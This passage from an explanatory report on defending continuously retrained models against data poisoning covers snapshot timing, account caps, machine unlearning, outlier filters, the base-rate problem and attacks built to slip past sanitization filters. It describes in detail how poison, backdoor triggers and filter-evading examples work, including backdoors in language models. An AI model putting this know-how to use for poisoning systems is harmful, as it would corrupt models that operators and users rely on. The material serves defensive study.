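Checking the hash does not detect this poisoning. The poisoned snapshot is an authentic copy of what Wikipedia contained at that moment, so every download matches the official hash.

Making the attacker keep control of the page for longer does help. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a single malicious edit would be visible for about a tenth of that period and would miss the snapshot roughly 90% of the time. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators made during that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in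 the data. Neither method would do much about articles that few people watch, or about changes that look fine to a human reader but affect what a model learns.

A general crawl of the web has no trusted moderators and no original version to compare with. For this case, Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. The NSA guidance adopted the idea in 2025 and also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

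The malware company faces the same choices, since it retrains at midnight and an attacker can submit files ten minutes earlier. It could quarantine new files until their labels stop changing. Antivirus engines took up to two weeks to catch up with the malware that Shaila G and Faloutsos altered, so labels taken after two weeks would have been much better than labels taken on the first night. But a detector that learns everything two weeks late will miss a lot of new malware. Requiring two partners to report the same file has a similar drawback, because a new attack may at first reach only one partner's customers.

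### Public contributors and fake accounts

Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes from the tenets of zero trust, and many training streams begin in such processes. Gmail's filter learns from the public's spam reports, Kuaishou's advertising model learns from what viewers watch and buy, and VirusTotal accepts files from anyone. An operator can secure everything that happens after the data arrive, but it can't apply the same rules to the people who create the data.

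Registration helps a little. Rose and colleagues describe a customer website that suddenly receives many requests from unknown or outdated browsers, which might indicate an automated attack. The operator could limit requests from those browsers. An attacker who used a current browser and a script that sent requests slowly would look like any other customer.

The operator can also limit how much any one account contributes. Suppose that honest users send N files a night, that the company accepts at most c files from each account, and that an attacker has m accounts. The attacker's share of the night's files is then at most

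mc / (N + mc).

With 560,000 honest files and a cap of 100 per account, an attacker needs 57 accounts to reach 1% of the stream, the share Nelson and colleagues used to make a spam filter useless. A cap makes crude attacks like this harder, especially if each new account requires a payment or a contract. It does much less against a precise attack. Lan and colleagues needed 0.015% to target one chosen app, which here would be 84 files, and a single account could send that many in one night.

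Because attackers can buy accounts, the company would do better to cap whole groups as well. For example, it could limit all anonymous uploads together to 5% of the training set. An attacker could then open any number of anonymous accounts without exceeding 5% in total. However, the company would ignore many honest uploads whenever the limit was reached. A firm limit also helps because some mathematical guarantees against slow poisoning hold only if the attacker controls a limited share of the data.

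Fake accounts also make agreement among sources less reliable as evidence. Fifty accounts that report the same label may belong to one person, so the company should count agreement only among contributors it has good reason to think are independent. Verified partner firms meet this condition better than anonymous users, although two partners may both have copied their labels from VirusTotal.

### Removing poison once the source is known

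Provenance is more useful after an attack than during one, because investigators can use it to find every file from a compromised account, including those that look harmless. Researchers have also proposed using provenance as a direct defence, and *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) cites one such method by Baracaldo and colleagues. A simple approach would be to train a model with and without the data from a suspect source and compare the two versions on trusted test files.

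If the company's list of bad files is complete, retraining from scratch without them removes their influence entirely. For a model that learns example by example, a method that takes less computation gives the same result. The operator restores the last version saved before the first bad file arrived, then replays everything that came afterwards except the bad files. If the attack began three weeks ago, the operator has to repeat three weeks of learning rather than several years. This method needs a saved version that is old enough and a complete, ordered record of the stream. Restoring the old version without the replay is faster still, but the detector loses everything it has learned about malware since then.

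To repair a poisoned model by deleting the bad data and retraining, the operator has to identify nearly all of that data. In one experiment in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a small patch of white pixels on 1% of the training images and gave all of them the same false label, which taught the model a backdoor. Retraining did not repair the model even after 80% of the manipulated images had been identified and deleted. In a training set of 50,000 images, the remaining 20% would be 100 images.

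This is why a good ledger is valuable. Inspecting a random sample of files finds only some of the poison, whereas searching the ledger by account finds everything that account sent. But if the attacker used 50 accounts and the company knows of only 40, the files from the other 10 will stay in the training data, much as some of the poison did when Goel and colleagues retrained their model.

Some of the damage may also have spread to files from honest sources. If the company uses the detector's verdicts to help label new files, a poisoned detector will have mislabelled some of them, and deleting the attacker's files won't correct those labels. The ledger should therefore record which version of the detector contributed to each label, so that the company can recheck the labels that a poisoned version influenced. Cursor would have a similar problem with Composer, because users' reactions depend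 on what the model wrote for them.

### Tests of machine unlearning

Retraining a large model can be very expensive. Researchers try to avoid this with machine unlearning, which means adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. They developed many of the methods to protect privacy by letting a company delete a person's data on request, and often suggested that the same methods would remove poison.

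Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method a list of all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to judge film reviews. No method matched retraining without the poisoned examples across all the attacks.

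The results depended strongly on the attacker's goal. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 lowered the classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 89.2% after retraining without them. Continuing to train on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%. Gradient ascent, which tries to reverse the updates that the poisoned images caused, left it at 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

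But continued training mostly failed when the attacker wanted errors only on chosen inputs. The model was accurate overall but still made the targeted errors. Gradient ascent reduced targeted errors in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, so success on one task did not reliably predict success on another.

Continuously learning systems keep training on new data, but later clean examples may not undo the poisoning. In the malware detector's update formula, each update is a multiple of the example's features x. If the trigger is a string that appears in no honest file, its feature is 0 in every clean example, so training on clean examples never changes its weight. Only an extra term that shrinks all the weights, or a correctly labelled file that contains the trigger, would reduce it.

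Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with simple models. The change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the updates from clean data. It was also larger than the change needed to remove randomly chosen clean examples, so a method with little compute might not move the model far enough, even in the right direction.

They also showed that a common test of unlearning can be misleading. The test uses the model's error on an example to guess whether the example was in the training data, and most of the unlearning methods did well on it. The researchers then added random noise to some training images, recorded the noise, and used the methods to unlearn those images. Afterwards they compared the noise with the directions in which the model was most sensitive to changes in each image. The two would have been unrelated if the model had forgotten the images,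 but traces of the noise remained.

Later work reports similar results. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on flipped labels and backdoors, again assuming that the operator had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. *Position* (2026) says existing methods still often fail to remove the effects of poisoning, and recommends using poisoning to test whether a model has unlearned anything. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can remain distinguishable from a retrained one even without poison.

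A method can sometimes work without the full list of bad examples. Goel and colleagues had one success with a technique that finds the parameters the known poison influences most and shrinks them. It removed their simple backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, which retraining could not do. But it also noticeably lowered the model's overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the manipulation swapped the labels of two categories, such as cats and dogs. Researchers are still working on backdoors. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) addresses backdoors in language models when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

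Attackers can also exploit the removal process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison designed to slow unlearning. Some unlearning methods take longer to remove certain data, so an attacker can repeatedly submit such data and ask the operator to delete it. An attacker could also submit poison together with examples that cancel its effect, wait until the model has passed its tests, and then request the deletion of the cancelling examples. Even removing those examples completely, by retraining from scratch, would activate the poison. The company should therefore test the detector after every deletion, just as it does after adding new files.

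## How is anomaly detection applied to a training stream?

Source checks miss poison in authentic files, so the security company also needs to check the data itself. Researchers first developed anomaly detection to find intruders in computer systems and later applied it to training data.

### From intrusion detection to learning systems

An intrusion detection system monitors computers or network traffic for signs of an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies for doing this. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attacks, for example by searching for a sequence of bytes from a particular worm. It finds listed attacks quickly but misses new ones until somebody adds them. Anomaly-based detection learns what is usual for a user or machine and treats any departure as suspect. It can catch new attacks,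 as well as thieves who log in with a stolen password and then behave unlike the account's owner, but it also raises alarms about harmless new behaviour.

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of this kind in 1987. The system records who did what to which file or program, and builds a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour. One test in the model takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past observations and raises an alarm about a new observation x if

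|x − μ| > dσ,

where the operator chooses d. Suppose a partner firm sends the security company 1,500 files a night on average, with a standard deviation of 200. If d is 3, a night with fewer than 900 or more than 2,100 files raises an alarm.

Many later detectors use machine learning. Some of them learn from labelled examples of attacks and, much like signatures, are weak against types of attack they have not seen. *CND-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2025) tested three standard classifiers on four network traffic datasets, and accuracy dropped substantially for types of attack that were missing from the training data. The paper's own detector learns what is normal from normal traffic alone.

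Its successor, *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026), assumes that the operator has a small clean reference set of normal traffic and a large unlabelled stream that may contain attacks. The system sorts the stream into clusters of similar records and treats a cluster as normal if at least one clean record belongs to it. It then trains a neural network to compute features that place records from normal clusters close together and all other records far from them. It fits a simpler statistical model to the features of the clean records alone and flags any record that fits this model badly. The system repeats this process as traffic changes and uses a replay memory to prevent forgetting.

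The researchers tested ACORN-IDS on five public data sets, the largest with 16 million records. They split each into four or five stages, with different attacks at every stage, and measured performance with the F1 score. This score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. When only the attacks changed between stages, ACORN-IDS's average F1 score was 44% higher than the best competing method's. When normal traffic changed too, the lead shrank to 18%.

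ACORN-IDS had no such lead on attacks from stages it had not yet reached. When normal traffic was also changing, it scored 57.2, while SLAD, an older detector, scored 58.7 and a much simpler method that used only the final statistical step scored 55.6. On one data set, ACORN-IDS scored 28.6 and SLAD scored 52.5. The results therefore support learning from the stream to keep up with attacks that have already appeared in it, but they do not show that it is better at catching entirely new ones.

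The attacks in these tests were ordinary network attacks, and none aimed to poison the detector. The design limits what a poisoning attacker could do, because the stream affects only the features, while the clean reference set defines what is normal. But when the neural network learns its features, attack traffic counts as normal if it shares a cluster with even one clean record. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker might teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity.

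### Activity, examples and effects

The security company can look for anomalies in the activity around its pipeline, in the training examples, and in how those examples affect the detector.

Monitoring activity is closest to traditional intrusion detection. The company records logins, access to the training store, the number of files from each account, and changes to labels. An alarm might go off when an analyst who normally corrects 30 labels a day changes 400, or when someone writes to the model registry at noon although training runs only at midnight. This works best against intruders who tamper with stored data or replace a finished model, since they usually have to do something unusual for the account they are using. It can also reveal a crude attack through an open channel, such as the surge of ransomware variants that McAfee researchers noticed. It reveals very little when a partner's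 account sends its usual 2,000 files and a few of them are poisoned.

In that case, the company has to examine the files. A filter can compare each file's features and label with those of known clean files, whoever sent it. This is the main option for anonymous uploads. It can also find labels that an intruder has changed in storage, if the new label doesn't fit the features. It doesn't help against someone who replaces the finished model, because that attack involves no training examples.

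Monitoring the effect means training the model on an example or a batch and testing what changes. Poison that looks ordinary may still cause errors, so this can catch files that pass the other checks. The company can also test a model update from another party by applying it to a copy of the model. The release tests described earlier do this for a whole night's data. They can find poison from any source, but only if the damage shows up on the test files.

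### Distance to the centroid and the slab score

An outlier filter gives each training example an anomaly score and discards the example if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the distance to the class centroid, which is the average of all examples with the same label. If x is the example's features, y its label and μ_y the centroid for that label, the score is

‖x − μ_y‖.

The filter measures each file's distance from the centroid of its labelled class. A typical malicious file labelled "benign" is therefore measured against the benign centroid, because it is very unusual for a benign file.

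This score treats all features equally, including those unrelated to whether a file is malicious, which becomes a problem when there are many of them. If 10,000 features each differ from the average by about one unit, the distance is about 100. An attacker who moves one important feature five units away from the average raises the distance only to about 100.1.

The slab score considers only the direction that separates the two classes. With μ₊ as the malicious centroid and μ₋ as the benign one, it is

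|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|.

The dot product is the example's distance from its own centroid, measured along the line joining the two centroids, multiplied by the length of that line. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) described both filters and called the one based on plain distance the sphere defence.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose the malware detector uses only two features, the number of times a program calls an encryption function and the number of files it opens. The average benign program has the values (4, 8) and the average malicious one (10, 16). The line between them is therefore (6, 8), which has a length of 10. The company discards a file if its distance exceeds 8 or, with the other filter, if its slab score exceeds 40. Three new files arrive, all labelled "benign":

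| File | Difference from benign centroid | Distance (limit 8) | Slab score (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 2) | (8, −6) | √(64 + 36) = 10, discard | \|6×8 − 8×6\| = 0, keep |
| B (7, 12) | (3, 4) | √(9 + 16) = 5, keep | 6×3 + 8×4 = 50, discard |
| C (10, 16) | (6, 8) | √(36 + 64) = 10, discard | 6×6 + 8×8 = 100, discard |

File C is identical to the average malicious program, and both filters discard it. File B lies exactly halfway between the benign and malicious averages, where a false label could easily shift the boundary between the classes. It isn't especially far from the benign average, so only the slab filter discards it. File A is very unusual, but it lies at right angles to the line between the two averages, so its slab score is 0.

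File A could still do harm. It makes 12 encryption calls, more than the average malicious program, and under the update rule from the first section, labelling it "benign" would lower the weight the detector gives to encryption. An operator could use both filters and discard any file that fails either, but would lose more clean files.

A filter's security also depends on which data its centroids are computed from. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) computes them from all the training data, including any poison, so an attacker can shift what the filter treats as normal. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) computes them from clean data that arrived before the attack. The attacker in that analysis knows the filter's exact settings but can't change them, which makes the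 system easier to defend, though the centroids gradually become out of date.

Koh and colleagues also describe a filter that discards examples on which the model's own loss is high. For linear models, it works much like the slab filter, except that training determines which direction matters. In the numerical example from the first section, the detector was 88% sure that a file was malicious when a copy labelled "benign" arrived. The logistic loss on that copy is 2.13, compared with 0.13 for the same file with the correct label, so it stands out. But if the filter lets five copies through and recalculates the loss after each one, the sixth has a loss of only 0.76, because the model has largely learned the false label. The filter therefore has to catch this attack early or keep using an older model to calculate the loss.

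### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction error

A centroid describes a class badly if the class contains several different groups. Benign software includes games, accounting programs and printer drivers, and the average of these may resemble none of them. A printer driver could be perfectly normal and still be far from the centroid. A nearest-neighbour filter avoids this by measuring the distance to similar examples:

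s(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues use k = 5, so a file gets a low score if at least five other files are close to it. If those five can include other new files, an attacker can submit six near-copies, and each will get a low score because the other five are close to it. A filter that compares new files only with a clean reference set doesn't have this weakness.

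*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) uses a small trusted set of this kind. It splits the set by label and fits a separate detector to each part, so the filter compares a file labelled "benign" only with trusted benign files. With a single detector for both labels, a typical malicious file falsely labelled "benign" would pass because it has many close neighbours among the other malicious files.

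Searching for neighbours by comparing 560,000 new files with 100,000 trusted ones requires 56 billion distance calculations a night. One method that Paudice and colleagues tested compares each new example with a random sample of only 20 trusted ones and uses the distance to the nearest. That reduces the work to about 11 million calculations, though the 20 files may not include anything like a printer driver.

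They also tested a score that takes account of how crowded each region is. The local outlier factor is

s(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x.

A score near 1 means that the region around x is about as crowded as the regions around its neighbours. A higher score means that x is more isolated than they are. Comparing x with its neighbours helps when some kinds of software vary much more than others. A distance of 3 might be normal between two games but suspicious between two printer drivers, if printer drivers are nearly identical.

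Reconstruction error is based on relationships between features. Large programs, for example, tend to open more files and also call more functions, so these features rise together. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which clean data vary most. The filter then describes each new example using only those directions, which gives an approximation x̂, and the score is the squared error

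‖x − x̂‖².

Reconstruction error can completely miss an example that follows the usual relationships between features but has unusually large values. Suppose benign programs in the two-feature example vary mainly along the direction (3, 4), and the filter keeps only that direction. File A then has an error of 100 because it combines many encryption calls with very few opened files. File B has an error of 0, and so does file C, the typical malicious program with a "benign" label.

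An autoencoder applies the same idea with a neural network, half of which compresses each example into a few numbers while the other half tries to rebuild it. The operator trains both halves on normal data, so they usually rebuild unusual examples less accurately. An autoencoder can capture more complicated relationships than straight lines, but Fuhrman and colleagues point out that it may also reconstruct an attack well if the attack shares enough features with normal data. ACORN-IDS therefore uses its autoencoder to compute features and then applies principal component analysis to them. Researchers looking for poison in neural networks have computed similar scores from the networks' internal activations.

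All these scores measure how unusual an example is, not how harmful it is. The first samples of a new malware family will also be unusual, and they are the files the detector most needs to learn from.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct test of harm as a defence for the spam filter SpamBayes. They called it Reject On Negative Impact. The operator trains one model with the new example and one without it, and rejects the example if it makes the model noticeably worse on trusted data:

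impact = errors after training with x − errors after training without x.

The defence was meant mainly to stop the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing an entire English dictionary (98,568 words in the experiments). When the organisation next retrains its filter, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

To test a message, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from SpamBayes's existing mail. They trained the filter with and without the new message, counted how many fewer legitimate messages it recognised with the new message included, and averaged the result over five random draws. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these numbers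 caught every attack message without a false alarm.

The result is clear partly because the training sets are tiny. One message among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, so its effect is easy to measure. Adding the same message to a training set of a million would probably have made no visible difference. An operator who uses this method should therefore test new examples on small models, even if the real model is large.

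In a larger experiment in 2010, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the defence again caught every dictionary message, but this time it also wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. After training on the remaining messages, the filter recognised slightly less legitimate mail (95% instead of 97%) but more spam (87% instead of 80%). Some of the rejected ordinary messages had apparently been making it worse at recognising spam.

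The method takes a lot of computation, as Paudice and colleagues object, because it retrains and tests a model for every example. In the 2010 experiment it made training about 100 times slower. For the malware company, testing 560,000 files five times each would require 2.8 million training runs a night. Even at one second per run, that would take a single machine 32 days. The company could test batches of 2,000 files instead, which would take less than half an hour, but a few poisoned files in a mostly clean batch might have too little effect to notice. It could also test only files that another filter has already flagged.

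More seriously, the method usually misses targeted attacks. To block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' study sends spam containing words the email is likely to include. The targeted email is not among the trusted test messages, so training on the spam changes few of the test results. In the 2010 experiment, the method rejected only 7% of attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them, because those messages shared more words with the test mail. Even then, the filter delivered only 21% of the targeted emails normally.

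The same would happen if someone poisoned the malware detector to flag one rival's app, or to accept any file containing a secret trigger. The company could add popular apps and other likely targets to its trusted test files, which would reveal attacks on those apps but not a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Thresholds and quarantine

There are several ways to choose the threshold for an anomaly score. Koh and colleagues discard a fixed share of each class, for example the 5% of files with the highest scores. This is easy to apply, but it removes 5% of the data even when there is no attack. If poison makes up more than 5% of a class, some of it must get through.

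Paudice and colleagues set the threshold using trusted data. For each label, they score the trusted examples and might put the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, so that about 1% of clean examples exceed it. The number of examples discarded can then rise during an attack and fall afterwards. A lower percentile catches more poison but also discards more clean data. The trusted set must not be too small, because with only 100 examples the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores.

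ACORN-IDS sets its threshold two standard deviations above the average error on held-out clean data. If errors are normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean records exceed the threshold. At that rate, the malware company would flag nearly 13,000 clean files a night. Real errors may not be normally distributed, so an operator should measure the false-positive rate on fresh clean data before relying on the 2.3% figure.

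Concept drift gradually makes any fixed threshold less accurate. When developers switch to a new programming tool, many harmless programs change at once and may all look abnormal. The company then has to update its clean reference set, and an attacker may try to poison that set too.

The company can quarantine files that score above the threshold instead of deleting them. These files would wait for a second check, such as a run on an isolated computer, a report from an independent partner or an analyst's decision, while the rest would go straight to the training store. This saves some unusual but genuine malware that an automatic filter would throw away, but it works only if the company can check quarantined files as fast as they arrive. With a threshold at the 95th percentile and no attack, 28,000 of the 560,000 files would enter quarantine every night.

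### The base-rate problem

A filter can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the examples it flags, because clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose a stream contains 1,000,000 examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned. The filter catches 95% of the poison and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It then flags

- 950 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, and
- 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones.

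That makes 10,940 alarms, of which only 950 (8.7%) flag poisoned examples. Another 50 poisoned examples get through. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need more than 900 hours to check them all.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of examples that are poisoned, d the share of poison that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

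pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, the share of correct alarms depends much more on the false-positive rate f than on the detection rate d. Catching all of the poison instead of 95% would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 8.7% to 49%.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection using a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would produce 20 suspicious records. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught a more realistic 70% at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be right. Studies of operators in power stations and factories led Axelsson to fear that security staff would soon ignore a system that was wrong half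 the time.

Public test data can hide this problem. In the five data sets used to test ACORN-IDS, attacks make up between 7% and 49% of the records. If it had the same 2.3% false-positive rate on a stream in which only 0.1% of examples were poisoned, about 4% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every poisoned example.

The problem is less severe for a filter that discards examples automatically. A false alarm then removes one training example and takes none of an analyst's time, and losing 1% of the clean data may do little harm. However, the clean examples lost are the most unusual ones, and may include most of the samples of a new malware family. The 50 poisoned examples that remain are about 0.005% of the filtered data, still some 20 times the share Carlini and colleagues used to make an image model mislabel a chosen picture. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches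 95% of whatever the attacker sends, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

Combining independent evidence can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company also monitors account activity, with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, and raises an alarm only when both systems flag a file. If the systems' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 100 false alarms and 900 correct ones, so about 90% of alarms would be correct, but about 100 poisoned files would get through instead of 50. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a legitimate new partner in a country where the company has no other customers may send unusual files at unusual hours and set off both systems.

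A zero-trust system's provenance records can also make the alarms easier to interpret. Suppose the 1,000,000 files come from 500 accounts that send 2,000 each, and all the poison comes from one of them. The filter flags about 20 files from each honest account and 960 from the attacker's, so an analyst can find the source almost immediately. If the attacker instead spreads the poison evenly over all 500 accounts, each will have about 22 flagged files instead of 20, and no account will stand out.

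## How well do outlier filters protect a model that learns online?

The example above assumed a 95% detection rate. A real filter's detection rate depends mostly on whether the attacker has prepared for the filter, and the harm from the poison it misses depends on how hard the learning task is.

### Attacks that ignore the filter

In 2018, Paudice and colleagues tested their filters against what researchers then called optimal attacks. The attacker in these tests knows the training data and the learning algorithm. The attacker's program starts with a few mislabelled examples and works out which small change to each one's features would raise the model's error fastest. It makes those changes, retrains the model and repeats until the error stops rising.

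This search tends to produce extreme examples, because a mislabelled example affects a linear model more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. In a demonstration with two features, each limited to values between −4 and 4, the poisoned example ended up at the edge of the permitted range, far from the genuine examples with the same label, where a filter can easily catch it.

The researchers trained a spam classifier on 200 emails and a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s on 800 images. They then added poison equal to 20% of the training set. The filter in the last column below measures the distance to the nearest of 20 trusted examples, and its threshold would let through about 99% of trusted data.

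| Task | Error without poison | Error with poison, no filter | Error with poison and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter did almost no harm when there was no attack, raising the error to 11.3% on spam and 3.9% on digits. Of the filters compared, the local outlier factor did best on spam but worst on digits. Paudice and colleagues attribute its poor result on digits to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features.

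A cruder attack was harder to filter. The researchers reversed the labels of randomly chosen genuine emails, which raised the error on spam to 18.0%. The filter reduced the error only to 14.9%, undoing less than half of the damage, compared with about 95% for the optimised poison. An email with a reversed label still has the features of a real email, and many real emails look similar whether they are spam or not.

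### Attacks that take the filter into account

The earlier attacks were optimal only against a learner with no filter. Later in 2018, Koh and colleagues studied the harder problem of finding the most damaging poison that a filter would keep. Solving this exactly takes too much computation, so they developed three attacks that approximate the solution in different ways.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" reports tests of attacks designed to evade outlier filters. The five filters scored examples by distance to the centroid, slab score, the model's loss, nearest neighbours or a form of reconstruction error, and each discarded the 5% of examples with the highest scores in each class. The attacker added only 3%, so the filters removed more examples than the attacker had added. Even so, the error of a spam classifier trained on emails from the energy company Enron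 rose from 3% to 24%, and the error of a classifier that tells positive from negative IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. The filters did stop older attacks that took no account of them.

The new attacks worked partly because they placed the poisoned examples close together, which lowers their nearest-neighbour scores and, after training, their loss. The attacks did less damage on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and telling dogs from fish.

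An attacker may not need to know which filter the operator uses. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed poison against an undefended model, balancing damage against the risk of detection. The models predicted numbers instead of categories, as a factory might when it estimates how soon a machine will fail. The poison got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. This can happen when a filter removes clean examples and keeps the poison.

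Each stealthy example does less damage than an extreme one, so the attacker has to send more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is often easy. Factories tend to buy their sensors from a few suppliers, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one sensor will probably let them into all the others of the same type.

They also point out that most of these defences require the operator to know what share of the data is poisoned, which operators rarely do. Their defence, BayesClean, doesn't need this number. It trains a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects examples according to where they fall within that uncertainty. It did better than earlier defences when the poisoned examples were stealthy and numerous. Like the experiments from 2018, these tests used fixed data sets, not streams.

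### The feasible set

Wang and colleagues studied what a filter achieves when the model learns from one example at a time with the logistic update rule from the first section. They describe each filter by its feasible set, the set of all labelled examples it admits. The learner updates on examples inside the set and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows the filter will send only examples from inside the set, and the filter will catch none of them. Against such an attacker, the filter helps by limiting where those examples can push the model.

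The simplest filter is a limit on the length of the feature vector, ‖x‖ ≤ R. It gives very little protection. Suppose the attacker wants to move the model from its current parameters w to chosen parameters w\*. The attacker sends an example that points from one to the other, x = γ(w\* − w), labelled +1, with γ small enough to keep x within the limit. The update rule then gives

new w = w + ηγ(w\* − w) / (1 + e^(w·x)).

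The model moves straight towards the target and covers some fraction of the remaining distance. Wang and colleagues prove that this fraction never falls below a fixed minimum, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series. If each example covered 10% of the remaining distance, 22 examples would leave a tenth of the original distance, 44 would leave a hundredth and 66 would leave a thousandth. In general, an attacker can get within ε of the target with

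K > C log(‖w\*‖ / ε)

poisoned examples, where C depends on the limit and the learning rate. Ten times the precision therefore costs only a fixed number of extra examples.

Lowering the limit R slows the attack. When R is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs. But a very low limit would also discard most of the honest data. The proof assumes that the attacker can choose any features within the limit, which is harder when the examples are programs that have to run.

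### When a filter makes a target unreachable

Other filters can stop some attacks no matter how many examples the attacker sends. Every update adds a positive multiple of yx to the parameters, where y is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. If every admitted example has a yx that points at least slightly in one direction, the parameters can only move further in that direction, so they can never reach a target on the opposite side.

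For example, the average benign program for the two-feature detector in the previous section was (4, 8), and the average malicious one was (10, 16). Wang and colleagues subtract the mean of all the data before training. With equal numbers of benign and malicious programs, that mean is (7, 12), so the two averages become (−3, −4) and (3, 4), each 5 units from the origin. To make the detector call malicious programs benign and benign ones malicious, the attacker has to move the weights in the direction (−3, −4).

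The centroid filter in that example had a limit of 8, so it admits a file labelled "malicious" that lies up to 3 units on the benign side of the midpoint. Training on such a file pushes the detector in exactly the direction the attacker wants, and the attacker can reverse the detector as quickly as if there were only a size limit. With a limit below 5, every admitted file lies on its label's side of the midpoint, and nobody can reverse the detector.

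The slab filter had a limit of 40, and the midpoint has a slab score of 50, so every admitted file is on the correct side and reversal is impossible. A slab score of 40 corresponds to a distance of 4 along the line between the averages, so a centroid filter with a limit of 4 would also prevent reversal. But it would discard more clean data, because it also rejects files that are unusual in other ways, such as a harmless program that opens very few files. With thousands of features, it might reject nearly everything. The slab filter is strict only in the direction that separates the classes, so it can prevent reversal and still keep most clean files.

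The slab filter's guarantee applies only when the attacker's target requires the model to move against the line between the two averages. An attacker who wants the detector to miss one kind of ransomware may need only examples like file A from the previous section, which passes the slab filter but lowers the weight on encryption calls.

A trustworthy labeller limits the attacker in a similar way, because the feasible set then contains only correctly labelled examples. If a straight boundary separates malicious from benign files, every correctly labelled example pushes the weights at least slightly towards the right answer, so an attacker who can't falsify labels can't reverse the model. The attacker can still choose correctly labelled examples that distort the model in other directions.

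When an attack is neither easy nor impossible, its result can depend on the length of the examples that the filter admits. Wang and colleagues describe a model with a learning rate of 1 and a single weight, currently 0.5, which an attacker wants to move to exactly 1. One example with a feature value of 1.629 is enough. If the filter admits only the value 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it admits only 20, at least 551, because the model already classifies such large examples very confidently and learns almost nothing from them. If the filter admits only 2.5, the first example moves the weight past 1, to about 1.06, and every further copy increases it, so the attacker never gets it to exactly 1.

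### When clean examples repair the model

These results concern an attacker who can insert poison anywhere in the stream and cares only about the final model. Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic attacker, who sees only what has arrived so far, can poison only certain positions, and wants the model to make errors throughout the stream. Clean examples that arrive between the poisoned ones may undo the damage, and two artificial tasks show how much this recovery depends on the task. In both, the learning rate is 1, the only filter is a length limit of 1, and the attacker may add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

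In the easy task, each example has a single feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model has one weight and is right whenever the weight is positive. Suppose the weight is 0 and a poisoned example lowers it to −0.5. The model now gets everything wrong, but the next clean example raises the weight to about 0.12 and the model is right again. If the attacker sends several poisoned examples in a row, the model takes more clean examples to recover. The number of errors on clean examples can't exceed the number of poisoned examples, so the attacker causes errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.

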